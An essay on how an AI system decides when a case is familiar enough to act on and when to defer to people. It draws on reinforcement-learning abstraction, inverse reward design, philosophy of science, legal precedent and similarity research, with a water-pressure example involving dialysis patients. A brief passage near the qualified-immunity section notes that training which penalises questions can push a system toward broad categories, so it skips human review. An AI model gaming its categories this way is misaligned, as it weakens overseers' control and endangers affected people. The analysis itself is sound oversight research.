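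Like the grouping by causal states, bisimulation splits a category over the smallest difference, so Ferns and colleagues turn it into a distance:

d(s, s′) = the largest value, over all actions, of c_R × (difference in reward) + c_T × (distance between the next-state probabilities)

The weights c_R and c_T set how much rewards and transitions count. The last term is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one set of probabilities into the other, where each amount moved is multiplied by the distance between the two states. With γ = 0.9, c_T = 0.9 and c_R = 0.1, "patient in hospital" is at distance 1 from "everyone well", and the two districts are 0.9 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.27 apart. The districts would be 0.027 apart if a patient in hospital lowered the reward only from 1 to 0.9, and at distance zero if it didn't lower the reward at all. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation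 Metrics* (2026) makes the general point that differences in transitions affect such a distance only through the differences in reward they cause.

A designer who knew the right reward could use this distance to make local generalization true by construction, because states that are close together have nearly equal Q-values for every action. The designer would still need a tolerance. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, observe that exact groupings don't help where no two situations are exactly alike, so they study approximate ones. One of these merges states whose Q-values differ by at most ε. If the largest reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, a system can collect at most 10 in total, and by the known bound a tolerance of 0.01 could reduce what it collects by as much as 2.

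Tolerances also blur the categories. Suppose the loss from a pressure cut is 0 in one district, 0.8 in a second and 1.6 in a third. With a tolerance of 1, the second district matches both of the others, but the first and third don't match each other. Rounding the values into bands gives definite categories, but whoever chooses the bands decides which close values to separate.

### When the system is unsure what is at stake

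All these definitions take the reward as given, but deferral is meant for systems that are unsure of the reward. The following argument is derived from the coarsest of the five groupings, but Li, Walsh and Littman did not prove it.

A system that has several candidate sets of values and doesn't know which is right can treat two situations as equivalent if each set recommends the same action in both. Suppose there are two sets, one that forbids a pressure cut only where there are dialysis homes and another that forbids it only where the residents haven't consented.

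| Situation | Values concerned with dialysis | Values concerned with consent |
|---|---|---|
| No dialysis homes, consent given | Cut | Cut |
| No dialysis homes, consent missing | Cut | Keep |
| Dialysis homes, consent given | Keep | Cut |
| Dialysis homes, consent missing | Keep | Keep |

Two categories are enough for either set of values alone, but a system that is unsure between the two sets needs all four, because each row has a different pair of recommendations.

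Now suppose there are twenty yes-or-no features and twenty candidates, each of which forbids the cut where a different feature is present. Any two situations with different descriptions differ in at least one feature, and the candidate concerned with that feature recommends different actions for them. The system can't merge any of the situations, so it needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 categories. At 1,000 decisions a day, it would take nearly three years to encounter every category, even if none repeated.

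A system that has to be neutral between all possible values can't group together any two situations that differ in some detail, because some possible values forbid an action in one and permit it in the other. It therefore has to use the finest grain, and since a fully described situation never recurs, it always defers.

A neutral system gains nothing by dropping the unanimity requirement and merging two situations whenever most of the candidates agree about them. The reason is the ugly duckling theorem, with values in place of properties. The four situations in the table allow 16 possible sets of values, one for each set of situations in which they could forbid the cut. Any two of the situations get the same recommendation from exactly eight of the 16. If all 16 are equally likely, every pair has a 50% chance of calling for the same action, so any fixed tolerance merges every pair or none.

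The system needs unequal probabilities. If it is 98% sure that the right values depend only on dialysis and consent, and accepts a 5% chance that merged situations call for different actions, it can ignore the other eighteen features and use four categories. It could get such probabilities from evidence about what people care about, but then its level of abstraction depends on that evidence and is no longer neutral.

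Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, faced a similar problem with several tasks instead of several sets of values. Their algorithm solves a sample of tasks, finds the features that matter in each, and keeps a feature for future tasks if it mattered in any of them. They call this the safe way to resolve conflicts. As in the derivation, every task with a new relevant feature makes the description finer for all the others. But they warn that if the sample is small or the new task is rare, the features the algorithm keeps may not be enough to find the best policy. A sample of 400 pressure reductions that included no dialysis patient would have this defect.

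### Knowing what matters without knowing what to do

Premise 4 of the circularity argument is that a system that can separate the situations humans would want to treat differently already has the values that deferral exists to protect. This premise conflates relevance (knowing that a feature matters to what should be done) with the verdict (knowing what should be done). A hospital receptionist may have a list of symptoms to report to a doctor immediately without knowing how to treat any of them.

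In the water supply example, dialysis and consent give four categories. The right action in each could be to cut the pressure or to keep it, so there are 16 possible policies, ten of which depend on both features. One of the ten forbids the cut only where dialysis patients haven't agreed to it, and another forbids it where there are dialysis patients or where consent is missing. A system given only the fact that both features matter can rule out six policies, but it must learn from people which of the other ten is right, which takes four questions, one for each category. Premise 4 is therefore false if "the values" means the verdicts.

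But four questions are enough only if the other eighteen features never make a difference. If all twenty could matter, the system might need more than a million. Ruling out those eighteen assumes far more about people's values and circumstances than "dialysis matters" does. For example, water that stands in lead pipes takes up lead, so a cut that slows the flow could matter to anyone with a lead pipe and a small child. A designer who had dropped pipe material from the description would have decided, without noticing, that it didn't matter.

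Because asking a needless question usually does less harm than failing to ask a necessary one, a designer may keep a few doubtful features. But each yes-or-no feature can double the number of categories, so ten unnecessary features could multiply it by 1,024.

Relevance and verdict are harder to separate when the feature is a quantity. Suppose the system knows that a drop in flow matters to dialysis machines but not how large a drop is dangerous. It would have to know where the verdict changes to draw a single boundary in the right place. It could instead divide drops of up to 50% into bands of one percentage point and ask about each. If it can assume that the verdict changes only once as the drop grows, it can find the band where the change happens with about six questions, because each answer halves the remaining range. That assumption is again knowledge about what people want, though much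 less than the answer itself.

So premise 4 holds only in a weaker form. The system needs some knowledge of what matters, and especially of what doesn't, but can leave the decisions to people.

### Reading the designer's reward as evidence

A system might get some of this knowledge from choices its designers have already made. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to drive to a target across dirt and grass. Her reward favours short routes and penalizes grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward has no sensible value for it, and a robot that maximizes the reward may drive into it. They propose that the robot treat the reward Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, and interpret it in light of the environments she had in mind when she wrote it.

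The central assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour, by their own true standards, in the training environment. In symbols, the probability of choosing a proxy reward w̃ when the true reward is w* is proportional to

exp(β × the true value, under w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

where β represents how good the designer is at the job. The robot then works backwards from w̃ to a probability distribution over w*. In their model a reward is a sum of features, each multiplied by a weight. If the training environment contains no lava, then every route there has a lava count of zero, and the weight on lava makes no difference to how good any route is. Alice's reward therefore gives no evidence about that weight, however carefully she chose it.

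Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot cautious. Suppose each dirt square subtracts 1 point from the robot's score, and the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The robot can take a short route over four dirt squares and one lava square, or a long route over eight dirt squares.

| Route | If lava is −10 | If lava is 0 | If lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
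| Short, over lava | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Long, over dirt | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximizes average reward across the possible weights takes the short route, as if it were sure that lava is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample possible weights and have the robot choose the route that does best in the worst case, which is the long one.

The researchers tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot's features included an indicator for lava, a robot using the method entered lava in fewer runs than one that took the reward literally. In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. Alice's reward might depend on either sensor, so the cautious robot went to a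 target on which both agreed.

The harder tests removed the lava indicator and described each square by 50 numbers. When the researchers fitted the reward directly to those numbers, the robot avoided lava nearly as well as before, because lava's numbers differed from those of the other terrains. Every method did worse when they first ran the numbers through a classifier that recognized only dirt, grass and target. The classifier had to label each lava square as one of those three, and sometimes chose "target".

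The water system's log resembles that classifier. It has no field for dialysis, so the 401st reduction is labelled routine. With such a field, or with raw readings of household flow, inverse reward design would make the system cautious even if no one had specified that dialysis matters. The system would need only the information that no earlier district had such a patient, and that its designers' choices were therefore uninformative about such patients. This goes further than premise 4 allows, since the system needs neither the verdict nor a list of relevant features. But it would be equally cautious about the sticking valve if that had its own indicator, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava.

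The method avoids the million categories of the earlier derivation because its rewards are linear. If each of twenty features adds a fixed amount to the reward, the system has only twenty weights to learn, however many combinations the features form. But then missing consent can't matter more where there are dialysis patients than elsewhere, so the linear form is a substantial assumption about values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method can't work well unless the robot gives some probability to a reward close to the true one. They add that if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no linear reward would come close.

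Someone also has to choose the neutral option. Worst-case planning depends on which features are set to zero, because the uncertain weights have no effect there. If "keep the pressure up" is the zero point, the system will lower the pressure only if every plausible set of values favours doing so, and vice versa. The researchers compared three reference points and got the best results from the average features of the training environment. They attribute this to how closely the test maps resembled the training maps, and expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

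Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the most important next step was for the robot to use its uncertainty to ask the designer further questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea. Its only assumption about the possible true rewards is that the system can start with a prior distribution over them and approximately update it. This allows nonlinear rewards, but someone still has to supply the prior. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the same cautious methods as the original work, including planning for the worst case and comparing each state with a set of baseline features. The system can use questions to learn the weights only of features it already represents, because it can't ask about any others.

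### How sure the system has to be

Suppose we have settled the respects in which cases are to be compared and only need to set the threshold for familiarity. Treating a case as familiar means accepting the hypothesis that it doesn't differ from its precedents in any way that matters. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgement. No hypothesis is completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

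A system deciding whether to defer should ask when the chance that acting alone would be a mistake, multiplied by the cost of the mistake, exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose a question takes £10 of an engineer's time. If the worst outcome is a dry lawn that costs £100 to repair, the system should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If the worst outcome is a patient's death, which the company values avoiding at £10 million, the threshold is one in a million. The evidence could be identical in the two cases, so even a thorough study of past reductions could not establish which threshold to use.

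Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them, and leave decisions to the people who act on those probabilities. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child, so no single decision to accept the batch could be right for both. Using the strictest standard everywhere doesn't help, because it is too strict for every less serious use.

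Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability as 5% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 5%. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view and granted that they might be fatal to it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. An operator's screen that shows "routine" or "unusual" instead of a probability would raise the same issue, since someone has to choose the probability at which the label changes.

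Jeffrey's division of labour is attractive for an AI system. The system would estimate how likely a case is to differ from its precedents in a way that matters, and people would decide what to do at each level of risk. But unless the system has a threshold set in advance, it must send every estimate to an engineer and wait for a decision.

Jeffrey also mentions making a separate decision about acceptability for each use. The water company could give the system a table rating how serious a mistake would be for each use, with rows for lawns, hospitals and fire hydrants, and the system could work out a threshold for each. The table wouldn't specify which action is the mistake, so the system would still have something to ask about. This would avoid the monkey-and-child problem for every use the company had listed. For an unlisted use, such as home dialysis, the system would have to fall back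 on a default row. With a high default rating, it would ask about every unlisted use, harmless or not, and with a low one it could treat home dialysis as no more serious than watering a lawn.

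## How courts choose the level of generality of a precedent

The water company's table of stakes needs a default row because nobody can list every use of water in advance. Lawmakers and judges can't foresee every dispute either, so a court often has to decide whether an earlier decision already settles the case in front of it. Common-law courts have done this for centuries. Lawyers on each side argue for the description that suits their client, and the judges write down their reasons.

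The usual starting point is the maxim "treat like cases alike", which goes back to Aristotle. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the maxim is empty until someone specifies which resemblances and differences are relevant. When a judge applies an existing law, the law determines which ones are relevant. Under a statute against murder, for example, killers are alike because they did what the statute forbids, whatever their hair colour. The water system has no such statute for the 401st pressure reduction, only 400 approvals that don't record which features of the district made the reduction acceptable.

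Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, agrees that the maxim to treat like cases alike needs outside values to determine who is alike and what counts as like treatment, but makes the stronger claim that once we have stated those values, the maxim is superfluous. Suppose the company adopts the rule "never cut off anyone whose life depends on the flow". Engineers who follow this rule already know what to do in every district, and adding "and treat like districts alike" gives them no further guidance. Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, quotes Westen's conclusion that we should banish equality from moral and legal discourse as an explanatory norm.

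This is close to premise 4 of the circularity argument, since it implies that anyone who can say which cases are alike already knows how to treat them. But here too, a system can know which districts are alike without knowing how to treat them. It still needs the comparison to learn what the engineers decided in similar districts.

Greenawalt (1983), in *How Empty Is the Idea of Equality*, replies that Westen defines the formal principle too narrowly and overlooks the normative force it has even as he defines it. The principle can at least require a reason for different treatment. If the engineers cut the pressure in one district and keep it up in the next, someone should be able to name a difference between the districts. When two cases that look identical in a system's records receive opposite rulings, the system could use this requirement to detect that its description has left something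 out. It wouldn't learn what was missing, and it couldn't detect an omission this way from 400 rulings that were all the same.

### How broad a precedent is

A precedent has more force in law than a past decision has in private life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that we care whether we decided well in the past, but we try to make the right decision now, even if it differs from our earlier one. A court bound by precedent follows the earlier decision even if it thinks that decision was wrong.

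In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, Schauer argues that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is misleading. A court occasionally faces the same question that an earlier court answered. Far more often, the cases are alike in some ways and different in others, as Goodman said of everything, and the judge has to decide which differences to ignore. Schauer concludes that judges ascribe likeness to cases rather than discover it, and that following precedent mostly means treating unlike cases alike.

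In an earlier article, *Precedent* (1987), Schauer argued that a precedent's strength depends on how broad a category people assign it to. Suppose an engineer once refused to cut the water pressure because a patient on home dialysis lived in the district. Later engineers could read the refusal as a ruling about dialysis, about medical equipment, about anyone whose health depends on the flow, or about anyone whom a cut would inconvenience. The first reading constrains them in a few districts and the last in nearly all. If they read it as a ruling about only that patient on that night, it constrains nobody, because those circumstances will never recur.

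Courts accept broad categories for reasons that only partly apply to deferral. Schauer says that under a system of precedent, courts disregard even relevant differences between cases to gain stability, predictability and some coherence among judges who disagree. He compares this to pass/fail grading, which gives the best student and the one who barely passed the same mark. But a litigant whose case is treated like an old one has at least had a hearing where a lawyer could point out the difference, while the water system treats the dialysis district like its precedents without a hearing.

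Lawyers disagree about what determines how broadly a precedent applies. The traditional answer is the holding, roughly the ruling and the reason for it. Schauer contrasts this with Arthur Goodhart's view, which looks to the material facts and result of the earlier case, and Larry Alexander's view that the exact words of the earlier decision bind later courts as a rule would. In *Bad beginnings* (1996), Alexander calls reasoning by analogy in law a fantasy. The American Legal Realists thought that judges mostly choose an outcome first and then look for a precedent to justify it.

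Even the traditional answer leaves room for choice, because courts disagree about what counts as a holding. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (Tyler, 2020) reports that most US courts count a statement as a holding only if the outcome depended on it, while several state courts and one federal court of appeals, the Ninth Circuit, count any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case. Tyler finds that the broader definition was associated with greater adherence to precedent in the Ninth Circuit, but also that it tempts judges to overreach.

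All these theories need more information than the water system has. An engineer who writes only "approved" gives no reason and no wording that could serve as a rule, and doesn't say which facts were material. "Approved, since nobody in the district needs a constant flow" would have settled the matter, but an engineer would write that only after thinking of people who need a constant flow.

Two readers can accept the same ruling and extend it to different categories of cases because they hold different prior beliefs about its purpose. Capps (2026), in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, argues that a judge who follows a precedent must treat its holding as true and, for the purposes of the case, update her other beliefs on that assumption. Capps uses Bayesian probability to describe how. Suppose two engineers accept as precedent a colleague's refusal to cut the pressure to a dialysis patient.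 One already believed that the company cares most about safety, so she extends the refusal to a clinic that sterilizes its instruments. The other believed that it cares most about avoiding lawsuits, so he extends the refusal to a laundry that often sues.

### The most specific tradition

If courts choose how broadly to read a precedent, a neutral rule for choosing would be valuable. A US Supreme Court justice proposed one in *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989). Michael wanted a court to recognize him as a girl's father. Blood tests showed a 98% probability that he was, and he had lived with her and her mother for a time. But her mother was married to Gerald, and California law treated the husband as the father. Michael argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of liberty, which, under the Court's earlier cases, protects interests rooted in the country's traditions.

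The outcome depended on how the justices described the interest. Justice Brennan, in dissent, asked whether tradition protects parenthood, and it plainly does. Justice Scalia asked whether tradition protects the natural father of a child conceived in adultery when the mother's husband wants to raise the child as his own. He found that it does not, and Michael, the natural father, lost.

Scalia defended his description in footnote 6 of his opinion. He asked why Brennan, having generalized to "parenthood", should not go further, to "family relationships" or even "emotional attachments in general". His own rule was to use the most specific level at which a court can identify a relevant tradition that protects the claimed right or denies it protection. He would consult traditions about natural fathers in general only if there were no tradition about fathers in Michael's position.

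Scalia's objection to relying on general traditions applies well beyond paternity. He wrote that they provide such imprecise guidance that they let judges dictate society's views rather than discern them. As evidence, he pointed out that Brennan and Justice O'Connor both appealed to tradition and reached opposite results. The footnote was also meant to leave decisions to elected legislatures, which decide when a court finds no constitutional right. Scalia said that his approach left the matter to the people of California. A court that uses a narrow description therefore leaves the question to someone else, much as an AI system does when it uses a fine-grained one.

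Only Chief Justice Rehnquist joined the footnote. O'Connor and Justice Kennedy joined the rest of the opinion but noted that the Court had sometimes described traditions more generally, as when it struck down a ban on interracial marriage. O'Connor didn't want to "foreclose the unanticipated" by imposing a single method in advance. Brennan listed earlier decisions that would have come out differently under the rule, including those that protected contraceptive use and unmarried fathers. He also observed that the presumption about husbands dated from a time when nobody could prove who a child's father was, which shows that a tradition described in great detail can outlast the reason for it.

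Brennan's alternative resembles the distance version of the deferral rule. He thought the Court should ask whether Michael's relationship with Victoria was close enough to the interests it had already protected, instead of looking for the right level of generality. This avoids naming a category but requires a standard of closeness. Brennan took his from earlier cases on unmarried fathers, which he read as protecting a biological link combined with a substantial relationship. Scalia read the same cases as protecting family units, and by that standard Michael's relationship with Victoria was far from the protected interests.

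### Why specificity has no single scale

Tribe and Dorf argue in *Levels of Generality in the Definition of Rights* (1990) that Scalia's rule can't do what he wanted because there is no single scale of specificity. Michael's case has several features, and a judge who finds no tradition that matches them all must drop one. Scalia's next step was to drop the mother's marriage and look at natural fathers in general. A judge could instead drop the father's sex and look at how the law treats natural mothers of children conceived in adultery, a description that is neither more nor less specific.

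Tribe and Dorf add that Scalia's starting point was already an abstraction. Leaving out Michael's hair colour was harmless, but Scalia also left out Michael's long relationship with the mother and his part in the child's early life. A full description would have included those facts as well as the adultery, and probably no tradition matches it. They find no more justification for Scalia's omission of the relationship with the child than for Brennan's omission of the adultery.

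The same thing can happen in a water log. Suppose the system's records contain two kinds of ruling. Engineers kept the pressure up in districts with dialysis patients, even though residents had consented to a cut. They approved a cut in districts with no dialysis patients, where nobody had asked the residents. A new district has dialysis patients, and nobody has asked the residents. If the system ignores consent, the closest precedents support keeping the pressure up. If it ignores dialysis, they support a cut. Each description drops one feature, so "use the most specific match" doesn't choose between them. With 20 features, there are 15,504 ways to drop five, all equally specific by this count.

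Tribe and Dorf conclude that choosing a level always involves values, and that a rule presented as value-free lets judges bring in their own without admitting it. *Finding Rights Specifically*, a law review article, quotes Justice Souter's similar remark in a 1997 case that how broadly a judge states the competing principles "may be dispositive".

Scalia had asked anyone who rejected his rule to announce some other criterion, which is a fair challenge because an imperfect rule may restrain judges better than none. *The Levels-of-Generality Game* (Siegel, 2025) quotes a 2010 opinion in which he still called a historically focused method the best available means of restraining judges. Tribe and Dorf reject even this limited defence, because they think value judgements are harder to criticize when a method hides them.

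Their own criterion is the distinction a typical judicial opinion draws between facts that were essential to the result and facts that were not. They argue that judges who attend to this distinction can generalize without merely imposing their own values. They also read the Ninth Amendment, which says that listing some rights does not deny others, as a presumption in favour of describing rights broadly. The presumption breaks ties much as a default row would in the water company's table. But it comes from a particular text about rights, and a designer who wanted a similar presumption for water would have to say which kind of mistake it should guard against.

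Their argument supports premise 3 but weakens the conclusion that people sometimes draw from it. If they are right, no value-free standard determines the level of generality. But they deny that this makes the choice arbitrary, because judges can still give reasons for it that others can assess.

### When one side gains from novelty

In US lawsuits against officials, whether the official pays damages can depend on how generally the court reads precedent. Under a doctrine called qualified immunity, officials who violate someone's constitutional rights don't have to pay damages unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. An official can therefore avoid paying by convincing the court that the case is new.

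In *Anderson v. Creighton* (1987), an FBI agent had searched a family's home without a warrant, looking for a bank robber who wasn't there. The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Scalia, ruled that the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches was too general to overcome the agent's immunity from suit, because plaintiffs could then defeat immunity every time by invoking a sufficiently abstract right. The law had to be clear enough for a reasonable official to understand that this particular conduct was unlawful, though no earlier court need have ruled on the very same act. The Court thus rejected the most general and most specific ways of defining the right, but did not choose among the levels in between.

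Later decisions differed on how specific a precedent must be. In *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002), Alabama prison guards had handcuffed a prisoner to a hitching post, once for seven hours in the sun without a shirt. The court of appeals gave them immunity because no earlier case had materially similar facts. The Supreme Court reversed, ruling that officials can have fair warning even in novel circumstances. In *Ashcroft v. al-Kidd* (2011), a man claimed that the government had detained him as a witness when it really suspected him of terrorism. The Court granted immunity, warned lower courts not to define established law at a high level of generality, and required existing precedent to have placed the question "beyond debate".

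In *Taylor v. Riojas* (2020), Texas officers kept a prisoner for six days in two cells, the first covered in human faeces and the second flooded with sewage. The court of appeals thought the law wasn't clear about so short a stay. The Supreme Court reversed again, because no reasonable officer could have thought the conditions acceptable.

The Court never said how specific a precedent must be. In *Hope* and *Taylor* it seems to have relied largely on how badly the prisoners were treated. An earlier case about six weeks of such treatment doesn't show whether it matters that a later case involved only six days. Anyone who thinks the difference obviously doesn't matter is relying on a view about what people may do to prisoners.

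It isn't clear how often these disputes decide a lawsuit. In *How Qualified Immunity Fails*, Joanna Schwartz (2017) examined 1,183 suits against police and other law enforcement in five federal districts. Defendants could have raised qualified immunity in 979 of them, and did so in about 38% of those. Courts dismissed 38 of the 979, or 3.9%, on that ground. These figures suggest that the doctrine ends few of the suits people file. They don't count people who never sued because they or their lawyers expected to lose, and a dismissal doesn't always depend on the level of detail.

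The official's lawyer describes the case narrowly and the plaintiff's lawyer describes it broadly, whatever they privately think. Unlike the official, an AI system usually benefits from a broad description, because it can act when a case counts as familiar. But training can reward broad or narrow categories regardless of whether they are good ones. A company's water system will score higher with broad categories if it is trained to finish jobs quickly and loses points for every question, and higher with narrow ones if it is penalized for unapproved mistakes but not for questions.

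A court has some protection against this because the opposing party argues for a rival description and a judge with no stake in the outcome chooses between them. Under the deferral rule, the system that would cut the pressure also classifies the cut. The dialysis patients can't object because nobody tells them that the system has classified the cut as routine.

Since *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), courts may grant qualified immunity without deciding whether the conduct was unlawful. When they do, the case creates no precedent, and the next official who does the same thing can again claim that the law is unclear. A designer should avoid copying this feature too, because a water system would have the same problem if busy engineers closed its questions without answering them.

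### Precedents made of factors

Courts and lawyers argue about similarity, but a formal model of precedent does not use it. Grant Lamond's *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005) argues that a precedent is a decision that the reasons on one side outweighed those on the other in the circumstances of that case. On this account, later courts must treat the decision as correct for those circumstances, but it does not lay down a rule. John Horty's *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) gives a precise version of this account.

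Each case is a set of factors, and each factor favours one of the two sides. In the simplest form of the model, an earlier decision settles a new case if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. For the water system the sides are "cut" and "keep". A past ruling to cut settles a new case when two conditions hold:

1. Every factor that favoured cutting in the past case is present in the new one.
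2. Every factor that favours keeping in the new case was already present in the past one.

A ruling to keep must meet the same conditions, with the two sides swapped. If no ruling settles the case for either side, the system defers.

Suppose a shortage next door and the residents' consent favour cutting the pressure, while a heatwave and dialysis patients favour keeping it up. The engineers first ruled that the pressure should be cut when there was a shortage and a heatwave. They later ruled that it should be kept up when there was a shortage, the residents had consented and the district had dialysis patients.

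| Factors in the new case | With the first ruling only | With both rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage | Cut | Cut |
| Shortage, consent, heatwave | Cut | Cut |
| Consent, heatwave | Defer | Defer |
| Shortage, dialysis | Defer | Keep |
| Shortage, dialysis, heatwave | Defer | Keep |

The fourth row is the district with dialysis patients and no consent, where the rule of the most specific match failed because the system had to choose which feature to ignore. Here it doesn't have to choose, because it takes into account which outcome each factor favours. If the engineers kept the pressure up for dialysis patients even though the residents had consented, the case for keeping it up is stronger where residents haven't consented. The system reaches this answer without measuring distance, setting a threshold or choosing a level of generality. The sticking valve from the earlier example favours neither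 side, so it isn't a factor.

### How much one ruling settles

The model also shows why 400 approvals can settle so few cases. Suppose there are ten factors on each side, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible cases. A ruling to cut with c factors in favour and k against settles 2^(10−c) × 2^k of them. If the engineers approved a cut with one factor in favour and none against, the ruling settles 512 cases, none of which has a factor against the cut. Another 399 approvals with the same factors add nothing. A single approval with two factors in favour and eight against would settle 65,536 cases. Hard cases, where many factors weigh against the cut, therefore make more useful precedents, but the water system's log has only easy ones. The 401st reduction has a factor against it that no approved case contained, so the system defers.

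Horty's fuller model lets the person who decides a case control how far the ruling reaches. A court gives a reason for its decision, which may mention only some of the factors that favoured the winner. The decision means that this reason outweighed all the factors on the other side. Suppose the engineers approve a cut during a shortage and a heatwave, with the residents' consent, and give "shortage" as the reason. The ruling also covers cases with a shortage and a heatwave but no consent, which the simpler model would leave open. A later court can still distinguish the case if a new factor favours the other side. An engineer who gives a reason when answering a question therefore also chooses the precedent's level of generality, and a reason that mentions fewer factors makes a broader precedent.

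The model can also handle quantities, if increasing the quantity always favors the same outcome. When the engineers have approved a 20% drop in flow, they have also settled a 15% drop, but not a 25% drop. This needs no threshold, but it draws an extremely fine distinction on one side of the approved value, because even a 20.1% drop is unsettled.

Suppose the engineers approve every cut, and the system sends them a question unless an earlier approved case was at least as bad on every quantity. With one quantity, the nth case triggers a question only if it is the worst so far. If the cases arrive in random order, the chance of this is 1/n, so the expected number of questions in 10,000 cases is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000, or about 10. The same reasoning extends to several quantities that vary independently.

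| Quantities that count against a cut | Expected questions in the first 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 49 |
| 5 | 900 |
| 10 | 6,100 |

With one or two quantities, the system rarely asks. With ten, it asks about most cases, because any one approved case has only about a one in a thousand chance of being at least as bad as the new case on all ten. Including every respect that might matter therefore has a serious drawback, as it does with distances.

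### What the factors presuppose

The system still needs the list of factors. If dialysis isn't on it, the only relevant factor in the 401st case is a shortage, with nothing new against the cut, so the precedents settle the case in favour of cutting. The model's answer is then as confident as the one based on the description "a routine pressure reduction", because both leave out dialysis.

It also needs the direction of each factor, meaning whether the factor counts for or against an action, though this alone doesn't settle what to do. Directions may be easier to obtain than verdicts. An engineer and a patient's doctor could disagree about whether one household's dialysis outweighs a shortage for ten thousand others, but agree that dialysis counts against the cut. The company could get the same directions from people with opposing views and leave the weighing to whoever handles each question.

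But some factors favour a cut in one case and weigh against it in another. Night usually favours a cut because most people are asleep and use little water. Some home dialysis patients run their machines overnight, though, and for them a cut at night may be worse than one in the afternoon. A system that always counts night in favour of cutting would treat a ruling that allowed a daytime cut to a dialysis patient as also allowing the same cut at night. The company could list "dialysis at night" as a separate factor against cutting, but only if someone anticipates the problem. Or it could avoid fixing which way "night" counts and apply each precedent only to cases at the same time of day, which is safer but roughly doubles the number of precedents the system needs.

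## Whether people can set the categories for the system

The factor-based model of precedent needs someone to list the factors, and the other methods also need input from their designers. The obvious source of this input is the people whom deferral is meant to serve. If they supply the categories, the system doesn't have to justify how broad or narrow those categories are, just as a new employee doesn't have to justify the company's rules about when to call a manager. People could judge which cases are alike and let the system learn from their judgements. They could also define a similarity measure, or write rules and approve kinds of action.

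### Whether people have a stable measure to learn

A system can learn a similarity measure from people most easily if their judgements fit a single measure. Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) gives reasons to doubt that they do. In its contrast model, the weight θ sets how much shared features add to the similarity of a to b. The weights α and β set how much the features that only a has and only b has, respectively, subtract from it.

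Tversky argued that people who are asked how similar a is to b focus on a, so they give more weight to the features only a has (α) than to the features only b has (β). In his study, 66 of 69 students preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Other students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, and on average gave higher ratings when the less prominent country came first. On his account, China has more prominent features, and they reduce the similarity more when China comes first.

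A distance can't reproduce this asymmetry, because the distance from a to b is the same as from b to a. The asymmetry could also affect deferral. Suppose the 401st pressure reduction shares features of weight 5 with its precedents and has one extra feature, dialysis, of weight 4. Let θ be 1, α be 0.8 and β be 0.2. If an engineer is asked how similar the new case is to the old ones, the answer would be 5 − 0.8 × 4 = 1.8. If the engineer is asked how similar the old cases are to the new one, it would be 5 − 0.2 × 4 = 4.2. A system that defers whenever similarity falls below 3 would defer under the first wording but not the second, so the wording could affect the patients' safety.

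The real effect is probably much smaller than in this example. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) asked 84 students to rate pairs of animals and countries on a nine-point scale. Countries averaged 5.48 in one direction and 5.39 in the other, and animals averaged 4.88 in both. Even five pairs taken from Tversky's study showed no asymmetry. They found an asymmetry in ratings only when they changed the design so that the same people judged both directions.

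Tversky also found that asking about similarity and asking about difference can lead people to choose the same pair. When he asked one group which pair of countries was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When he asked another group which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanys. His explanation was that people knew more features of the Germanys, both shared and distinctive, and that people give shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference. An engineer who knows a district well might therefore call it both very like and very unlike its neighbour, depending on the question.

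The other items on a list can matter too. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and varied only the third country.

| Countries offered | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

He concluded that the third country changes how people group the others, which changes their similarity. With Poland on the list, Austria and Sweden seem to belong together as countries outside the communist bloc. When Norway replaces Poland, Sweden belongs with Norway, leaving Austria with Hungary.

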